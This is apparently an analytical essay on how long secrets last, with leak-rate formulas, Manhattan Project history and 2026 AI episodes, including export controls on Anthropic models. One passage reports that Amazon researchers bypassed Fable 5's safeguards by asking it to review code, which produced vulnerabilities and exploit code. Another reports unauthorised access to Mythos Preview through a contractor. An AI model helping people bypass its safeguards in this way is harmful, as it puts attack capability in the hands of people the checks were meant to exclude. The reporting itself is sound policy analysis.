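The best-known attempt to measure p is *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (PLOS ONE, 2016) by the physicist David Robert Grimes, who wanted to test whether scientists could be hiding a faked moon landing or a cure for cancer. He took three scandals that insiders had exposed, assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backwards to the leak rate.

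| Scandal | People (upper estimate) | Years until exposure | Implied p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee, a US study that left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest figure, about 4 in a million, so that his estimate would err towards secrets lasting longer. At that rate, at most 1,257 people could share a secret for ten years and keep the risk of exposure within 5 per cent.

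His formula sets the expected number of leaks per year at 1 − (1 − p)^N instead of the Np used above. The two are almost equal when Np is small, but his can never exceed one leak a year, so very large conspiracies last longer in his model. For a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, his formula gives 3.7 years until exposure is 95 per cent likely, while the simpler one gives 1.8. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) later fixed an error in his equations for groups that change in size, but the error did not affect his results for groups of constant size.

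All three secrets came out, which could make Grimes's estimate of the leak rate, p, too high. Suppose that 100 groups of 1,000 people each keep a secret for ten years, and that the true leak rate is one in a million per person per year. Each secret has about a 1 per cent chance of leaking, so about one of the 100 will leak. A researcher who hears only about that one, at the end of the ten years, and applies Grimes's method will estimate p at 69 in a million, 69 times the true rate.

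Grimes concedes that this bias may exist but thinks his generous estimates of how many people knew each secret outweigh it. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. If only 1,000 of them knew about the programme, the implied leak rate would be 30 times higher, at about 1 in 8,000. The two errors shift the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. For 3,000 people over one year, his lowest rate gives a 1.2 per cent chance of a leak and his highest gives 52 per cent, which is too wide a range to plan with. All three cases also involved wrongdoing that gave insiders a moral reason to speak. Staff who think a secret protects the public may be more discreet, though they may have more buyers for what they know.

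### Half a million people and an atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a better test because historians can see both what leaked and what did not. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), gives a peak of 125,310 employees in 1944. Turnover was high, averaging 17 per cent a month among construction workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, so about half a million people had worked on the project by the end of the war. Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, never had more than a couple of thousand people.

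General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, relied on compartmentalisation, or telling each person only what the job required. According to Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*, when Bill Wilcox, a recruit at Oak Ridge, asked at his interview what he would be working on, the answer was, "No, can't tell you. Secret! Secret, secret, secret!" Many workers learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

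Manhattan Project workers who did not know its purpose could still talk about what they had seen. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) quotes the project's own history, which records more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or other leaks from September 1943 on, most of them apparently accidental. In one episode, clergymen in the American South preached about the "devastating energy" in tiny amounts of uranium 235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

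*The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) ranks a March 1944 article in the Cleveland Press as the most serious leak. A reporter on holiday in New Mexico had picked up local gossip about a "mystery city". His article gave the name and approximate size of Los Alamos, named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as its director and mentioned reports of huge explosions. It was wrong about the purpose of the work, which local people thought was to develop chemical weapons or a beam that would stop the engines of German aircraft. Groves considered having the reporter drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that the man was in his sixties.

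That article shows fairly precisely what non-experts can reveal. Thousands of builders and shopkeepers around Santa Fe knew that something important was going on and who was in charge, but none of them could have told a spy how to build a bomb. *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2013) recounts that in Washington, too, the existence of an atomic weapon project was an "open secret" among politicians and journalists shortly before Hiroshima. Germany still seems to have learned very little. Its captured physicists were surprised by Hiroshima and at first suspected propaganda. Wellerstein attributes much of Germany's ignorance to luck.

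### The experts who talked

Spies inside Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union a reasonably complete account of how the plutonium bomb was meant to work. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, notes that project security listened to telephone calls and read letters there without catching a single spy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist, and Theodore Hall, who was 19 when he decided to help the Soviet Union, both understood the work. Fuchs also passed on early research on the hydrogen bomb. David Greenglass, a machinist, passed on what he saw in the workshops.

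Compartments did little to protect the method from Fuchs, who was allowed to work outside his own. London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* explains that Oppenheimer drew him into discussions of every aspect of the work, so he knew more than most of his colleagues. Oppenheimer had good reason to, since scientists solve problems faster when they can talk to each other. Leo Szilard complained after the war that secrecy had slowed the project down. An AI company faces the same tradeoff between speed and secrecy, because the person who contributes most across teams could also reveal the most.

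The project's records allow a rough estimate of p that does not start from a famous scandal. If the workforce averaged 100,000 over two years, 1,500 cases of loose talk come to about 1 per 130 people per year, counting only the cases investigators found. Historians have also identified at least four spies at Los Alamos who deliberately betrayed the method, including the subject of the laboratory's article *Oscar Seborer*. Four among 2,000 people over two years is 1 in 1,000 per year. At that rate, keeping the chance of a spy below 5 per cent over two years would mean telling the method to no more than 25 people. The comparison with a modern company is loose, because these spies were helping a wartime ally and acted largely from political conviction. But 1 in 1,000 is a much more sensible planning figure for valuable technical secrets than Grimes's 4 in a million.

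It is less clear how much the spying mattered. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, after redoing the work independently because it did not fully trust the stolen information. Wellerstein guesses that it would have succeeded at about the same time without spying, since its main difficulty was getting uranium. Generals like Groves never expected a permanent monopoly. They argued that secrecy would make a rival spend more money and time, and by that standard even a secret that has leaked in several places can be worth keeping.

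### When nobody needs to leak

The leak formula covers only disclosure by people who know the secret. Outsiders can also discover it, and secrecy sometimes gives them the first clue. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and worked out that they had a bomb programme. A group of Indian physicists reached the same conclusion.

After the war, many scientists said that the only real secret had been that a bomb could work, and that the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed it. Groves's side replied that industrial know-how would still take years to recreate. The Nth Country Experiment tested part of this dispute. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few young physicists with new doctorates and no access to secret weapons data to design a nuclear bomb from published sources. By 1967 they had a design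 that experts considered credible. They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, so they didn't have to wonder whether to give up. But they produced only a paper design, and making the fissile material had accounted for well over half the cost of the Manhattan Project. The experiment therefore supports the scientists on bomb design and Groves on the difficulty of production.

Britain's secret invention of public-key cryptography is an even clearer example, because others needed no factory to reproduce it. Public-key cryptography lets two people who have never met communicate privately, and most of the internet depends on it. James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ told the public nothing until 1997, but its monopoly on the idea lasted only six years.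 The Americans Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT soon followed with RSA, which is essentially the method Cocks had found.

Independent discovery can be added to the leak formula. If outsiders find the secret at an average rate of r times a year, the chance that it stays exclusive for t years is

exp(−(Np + r)t).

Suppose that 50 people know an idea, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it per year, and that outsiders would take a year on average to find it. The chance that it stays exclusive for a year is exp(−1.05), or 35 per cent. Cutting the group to 25 people raises this only to 36 per cent, and a group that never leaked would reach 37 per cent. When rediscovery is this fast, stricter secrecy inside the company makes almost no difference. If rediscovery would take 50 years on average, the same cut reduces the yearly chance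 of losing the secret from 6.8 to 4.4 per cent, which may justify the effort.

### Outsiders inside Mythos Preview

Fortune reported the existence of Anthropic's Mythos Preview before the company had announced it, after a security lapse left details of the model in a database that anyone could read. The leak did little harm, because Anthropic was about to announce the model anyway.

The next loss was more serious. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day it was announced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group also used information leaked earlier from another company. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.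 Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through the systems of one of its vendors.

David Lindner, a security chief with 25 years in the industry, said the leak was bound to happen. About 40 companies had the model, and he thought thousands of their employees could probably use it. With 3,000 people and a yearly rate of 1 in 1,000 per person, the formula gives a 95 per cent chance of a leak within a year, so he was right on that timescale. But the same figures give only a 0.8 per cent chance of a leak on the first day. Most likely, the approved users were the wrong people to count. The group that gained access came in through a contractor and was actively looking for a way in, whereas the formula assumes that people let secrets slip now and then.

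Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model if an online forum had reached it. That is plausible but does not follow, because one forum member was well placed to get access. The forum members could use the model but did not have its weights or the methods behind it, so Anthropic could in principle shut them out. Their own secret lasted less than three weeks before somebody familiar with the group described it to Bloomberg and showed documents.

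A holder that shares a model widely should expect some unauthorised access every year and should plan to detect it quickly. If 200 organisations each have 25 users, and 1 user in 1,000 lends or loses control of their account each year, the holder can expect five cases a year. If each case takes two weeks to detect, outsiders can use the model for a total of ten weeks a year. If each takes a day, the total is five days. Faster detection helps because the holder can end the access by closing the account, whereas people who learn a secret method still know it after the leak is found.

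### The cryptography warning of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a harder problem later in the year, when unreleased models at each company found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. Because these weaknesses affected systems in use, the companies told the US government and kept the details to themselves. In July, Anthropic had published similar work in full. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks, found with Mythos Preview, on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Those attacks didn't affect any system in use.

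On 2 December the NSA urged owners and suppliers of the most sensitive American government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. It disclosed that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. In a joint statement quoted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), the NSA and two other American bodies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". None of the three named an algorithm that the discoveries had weakened.

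Experts started guessing the same day. The NSA had told operators to list every use of certain algorithms, including most elliptic curves, a family of public-key methods with short keys. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026) noted that the list included the widely used 256-bit curves but not larger curves or RSA. He concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than previously thought, and that the attack probably ran on ordinary computers. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Ryan Hurst (2026) was less sure. The agency's older guidance already preferred the larger curves and long RSA keys, so he would have expected the same list without any new attack. Neither the government nor the companies have confirmed Valsorda's reading. If he is right, outsiders needed only a few hours to learn which algorithms to attack.

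Others guessed wrong. Otto linked the warning to papers that Anthropic had published that week on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, but the companies later said the two were unrelated. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, told engineers to assume that RSA was affected too. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, records that he then retreated to advising people to follow the NSA's guidance. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reported on 3 December that bitcoin had fallen to a two-year low. Most cryptocurrency wallets rely on elliptic curves, so even a vague warning about them frightened investors, whether or not anyone could carry out the attack.

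The Financial Times named the two companies on 3 December, and they confirmed it two days later. Anthropic's *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) describes the weaknesses as mathematical and long-standing. The companies said the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said they were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. British officials briefed by the NSA vouched for the result. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

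Defenders can't replace an algorithm unless someone tells them which one to replace, but attackers can learn from the same advice where to look. The officials compromised by recommending the replacement without explaining the problem. That was probably the best choice, because engineers could act on it and an attacker still had to work out the mathematics. It also left ordinary companies unsure how urgently to act. Most people don't need to keep secrets for as long as the NSA does. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, points out that the agency wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more and worries about adversaries who record messages now to decrypt them decades later.

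### What two finds imply about a third

Two companies working separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that the discovery was within reach of any laboratory with a strong enough model. A simple rule from probability gives a starting point. If k of n laboratories that tried have succeeded, and nothing else is known about how hard the task is, the chance that the next one succeeds is

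(k + 1) / (n + 2).

With two successes in two known attempts, Laplace's rule of succession estimates a 3/4 chance that the next laboratory to try will succeed. If two other laboratories tried and failed without disclosing it, the estimate falls to 1/2. The public doesn't know how many tried. Both estimates apply only to laboratories with models about as good as those of the two that succeeded, and more laboratories will have such models over time.

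The joint statement does not establish that both companies found the same weakness, and the evidence is weaker if they found different ones. American laboratories also read the same papers, use similar methods and hire from each other, so their successes are not fully independent. This shared background would make another American company more likely to make a third find than a laboratory that works differently. The companies seem to expect competition, as they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs".

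The search may also take little time. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find its attack on HAWK. Nobody has published a similar figure for the December weaknesses, and finding them may have taken far more work. But if a search takes days of computing, a laboratory that has just heard a warning can repeat it many times before defenders finish replacing their systems. The two companies plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027.

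Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA had known of the weakness for a decade and went public only because AI could now find it. The agency did drop a 256-bit curve from its recommendations in 2015, but Bellovin attributes its change of course that year to a new worry about quantum computers. Whitehouse's statement that the discovery is new also counts against the theory, although an official guarding such a secret would be unlikely to admit it. GCHQ's 27 years of silence show that an agency can keep a mathematical secret that long, but there is no direct evidence that the NSA kept this one.

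### Why short ideas are hard to guard

Limits on outgoing data work for model weights because weights are enormous. But a written account of a mathematical attack might take up only 3 kilobytes, which could be sent in under a second within a limit of 1 gigabyte a day. A researcher who understands the idea doesn't need to send anything, because they can remember it and take it to their next employer, and a security search can't find it.

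A short idea is also easy to check. When Soviet spies stole parts of a nuclear design, the Soviet Union had to worry that they contained mistakes or a deliberate trap, and checking them required a large industry. Someone who hears a rumour about a cryptographic attack can try it on a small example the same afternoon. Easy checking also makes partial information valuable. Someone who learns only that a weakness lies in one family of algorithms can ignore all the others and have an AI system try thousands of variations within that family.

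AI training methods may not stay secret for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The company explained the general approach and showed that more training and more thinking time both improved the results, but kept the details secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, with its weights and a description of its training. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of copying its models' answers, so the work may not have been fully independent. Even so, one of the industry's most valuable secrets lasted only four months, and rivals already knew from OpenAI's announcement which approach to try.

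Other parts of a training method are closer to Groves's industrial know-how. A large training run depends on thousands of small decisions about data, software and how to handle machine failures, and no single employee knows them all. A rival who hires one researcher gets the main ideas and some of these details, but has to rediscover the rest through expensive trial and error. A company can protect this knowledge by dividing it among teams, though this slows its work. It should be especially careful to protect its record of failed experiments, which is easy to overlook and would let a rival avoid the same mistakes.

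Compartmentalizing a secret works best when the secret is a long recipe and worst when it is a single insight. A company whose lead depends on one short idea should assume that rivals will have the idea within months of hearing that it works.

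## Government orders over who may use a model

A government can take away a company's control over who uses its model, even if the company guards its weights and secrets well. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. This was the first time the United States had used export law to control access to an AI model.

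### From a voluntary process to a shutdown

Ten days earlier, on 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order that was meant to keep government review voluntary. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber skills. The director of the NSA would decide which models were strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and officials would help select those partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May had allowed 90 days, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. The signed order stated that this part did not authorise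 any requirement for a licence to release a model.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners on 9 June. American and British officials had reviewed Fable beforehand. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. On 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

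A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. Its central sentence, quoted by News Times (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees. The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers and kept its older ones running. Britain's AISI was testing the two models when it lost access.

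On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time", and that the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

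The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the reported technique. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was available again only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

### How remote use became an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreigner in the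 world was unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that the letter cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

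Neither provision establishes that a person who types a question into a model on an American server has received an export. The regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable sees only its answers, never its weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department had taken a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website. In January 2026, the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote use under export law, apparently because its members thought existing law did not cover it.

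The government could reply that access amounts to a release because it makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review counters that, for ordinary software, the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States the version that computers run as a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison seems good, although distillation is now much easier than reconstructing a large program by hand.

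In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the order's legal basis more plausible but shows that it depends on what the government was controlling. The model's weights fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mainly have affected foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Individual answers might also count as controlled technology if they contained information necessary for, say, a cyberattack. That could justify blocking exploits, but it could justify blocking every conversation only if Anthropic's filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

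No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June because its developers included Canadians working from Canada. Its complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that no statute gave the department this power and that Congress must clearly authorise such important decisions. Spencer Fane, the firm representing Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, once foreign users had access again. The government could therefore use the same legal theory again.

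### Whether the order was justified

The government had two concerns. Lutnick's letter said that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain the models. In public, officials talked mostly about the jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who used to run his AI policy, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said, according to Tom's Hardware, that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly".

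Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could produce the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

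Anthropic's tests show that Amazon's demonstration was poor evidence of an exceptional danger, but they do not establish how far someone more skilled could have taken the technique. Officials who had first seen the report a few hours earlier could reasonably worry about that. But they could also have run the same requests on GPT-5.5 and seen that the case was weaker than it looked.

The order was also poorly matched to the danger. It did not cover American criminals, for whom a jailbreak works just as well. Mythos 5 had no cyber safeguards to bypass, so Amazon's finding gave no new reason to take the model away from its vetted partners. Fear of foreign spies explains why the order focused on foreigners, but hardly why it included Canadian programmers and British government testers.

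Some observers suspected that the June order was retaliation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly did not plan similar export controls on other models with comparable skills. However, the restricted release of GPT-5.6 suggests that officials were also worried about OpenAI's models. On the public evidence, quickly restricting the reported technique was defensible, but removing both models worldwide was not.

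### What a licensing body needs beforehand

Four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions while the models were still off (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what technical evidence the department had, whether unrestricted models could do the same, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and who could restore access and on what criteria. A licensing body should have answers to such questions ready before it acts. The table lists the main preparations.

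| Need | What happened in June | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence standard | The letter gave no details of the concern | A written finding, after an independent tester has repeated the result and tried it on rival models |
| Identity checks | Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans | Verified accounts for the most dangerous functions |
| Exemptions for defenders | Approved partners waited two weeks | A standing list of defenders, including allied ones, who keep access |
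| Appeal | A customer had to sue | Fast review by a court, with secret evidence if necessary |
| Route back to service | The order applied "until further notice" | Stated conditions for return, and an expiry date |

Checking every user's nationality would be a poor use of money. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and checking 100 million of them at $2 each would cost $200 million. A passport would also not be enough to show whether someone is a "foreign person" under these rules, because the term excludes foreign citizens with permanent residence in the United States. Verifying the few hundred organisations with access to Mythos would be much easier. Lutnick took this approach in his second letter, which approved whole organisations together with their foreign staff.

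Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a permanent review agency with its own legal powers. It would normally have 30 days to examine a model before release. If someone reported an acute threat, it would have 72 hours to check that claim against its earlier tests. It could then issue a temporary order, which would lapse unless the agency produced a written finding within 30 days. The remedy would depend on the danger. A narrow jailbreak might require a patch and monitoring, while a more serious one might require more restricted access and better logs. Only an acute national security threat would justify an emergency order.

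A rough calculation shows why these intermediate remedies matter. Suppose a shutdown costs $50 million a day, and officials see a 10 per cent chance that a reported bypass will do $200 million of harm a day. Shutting the model down while they investigate prevents $20 million of expected harm a day, less than it costs. If sending all security questions to a weaker model costs $2 million a day and prevents four-fifths of the harm, it prevents $16 million of expected harm a day, far more than it costs. At these costs, a full shutdown is the better choice only when the expected harm exceeds $240 million a day, because preventing the last fifth is then worth more than the extra $48 million.

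Rasser's timetable depends on an agency that already knows the models well. The obvious candidate is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has carried out more than 40 evaluations. But it has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need $84 million a year. Without that money, officials would probably spend the 72-hour review deciding which company to believe, as they did in June.

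### Allies that depend on American models

The order cut off governments and businesses in friendly countries without warning and usually without a remedy in their contracts. Woodward and Rogoyski argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026) that access to the strongest models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that a country that produces them can now revoke access within days. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run such models. A country that loses access may still face attackers who use open-weight models or fraudulent accounts.

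Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. That seems right, since American customers lost the models too. But allies are exposed whatever the American motives, because a hospital whose defences stop working is no safer if the cause was a domestic dispute. A producer state can also restore access selectively and ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States.

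Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States, and Russia and China also built theirs. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Frontier AI would be harder to duplicate because a model falls behind in months, while a navigation system stays useful for many years. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single cluster for training a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

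Most countries cannot train a rival to Mythos, but they can prepare to lose access to it. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using at least two independent suppliers and keeping an open-weight model on computers in the country. They estimate the computers would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Governments should store the weights themselves and regularly practise switching to the backup. In July, American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, so a foreign download or hosting service might disappear too.

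Such a fallback would be useful but clearly weaker. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. On 41 harder exploit tasks, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so about 20 times on average. Running Kimi K3 well also takes 64 or more specialised chips. But for much everyday defensive work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, a country does not need the strongest model. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a country with little money would gain more security by patching its systems than by training a model.

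The remaining exposure is a matter for diplomacy. Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions and remedies. A standing exemption for allied defenders looks like the most valuable of these, and the United States would give up little by granting it, since many of those defenders protect systems that American companies also use. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that what happened in June may have been an aberration, but they expect governments to reuse a power once they have tried it. The government's role in choosing OpenAI's first partners supports that expectation.

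### American law in December 2026

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August and kept it private. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The threshold for covered models is classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that month that the companies the White House invited to a meeting had agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry did not know which models it covered. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the framework a de facto licensing system. Conner also found it unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters a good deal to AISI. Participation is formally voluntary, but every developer has known since June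 what the government can do to a company that displeases it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares Congress's three serious proposals for binding rules. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on licensing by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. None would override stronger state laws. Separately, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

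Amodei has repeatedly asked for legislation. Two days before the June order, he called for compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He also wanted the government to be able to block a release, with protection against political favouritism. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes that the government also be able to block risky training, and that a company be required to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

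The waiting period would fill a gap in the June executive order, which concerns the release of models to trusted partners and does not limit developers' internal use of them. Under the order, a company could use an unreleased model to speed up its research for months without triggering any review. But the waiting period would be difficult to enforce, because inspectors would have to decide what counts as "much stronger" and would need access to internal logs to see whether the model had helped with the research.

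Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. The charge has some merit, because a review that costs $5 million takes 0.1 per cent of a $5 billion budget but 10 per cent of a $50 million one, so the same rule can hurt a start-up and barely affect Anthropic. But the waiting period would mainly slow whichever company had the strongest model. Rasser argues that the existing system is easier to capture than a public agency would be, because in June one chief executive's private report to a cabinet secretary was enough to set off a worldwide shutdown.

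Much of this dispute is about where to set the threshold. In October Sacks attacked a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that would cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The Biden-era rule on exporting weights used a threshold ten times higher. Any fixed threshold will work less well over time, because more start-ups will cross it as computing gets cheaper, and better training methods will let developers build dangerous models without reaching it. A test of capability would avoid both problems, but the government's test is classified, so a start-up has to ask officials whether its model is covered.

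## Agreements between states and how to verify them

An American order binds American companies, but it cannot stop a laboratory abroad from training the same kind of model. If that laboratory publishes the model's weights, the United States will have given up sales and defensive uses in exchange for a delay. Officials who expect this have little reason to restrict anything. On 16 September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

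An agreement between states has to settle who may hold the system, what is forbidden, how inspectors will check compliance, and what the excluded countries receive in return. Diplomats faced the same questions over nuclear weapons, and after a first attempt that failed within months, they reached an agreement that has lasted more than fifty years.

### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

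In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and would license the harmless uses. Its inspectors would have free access, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

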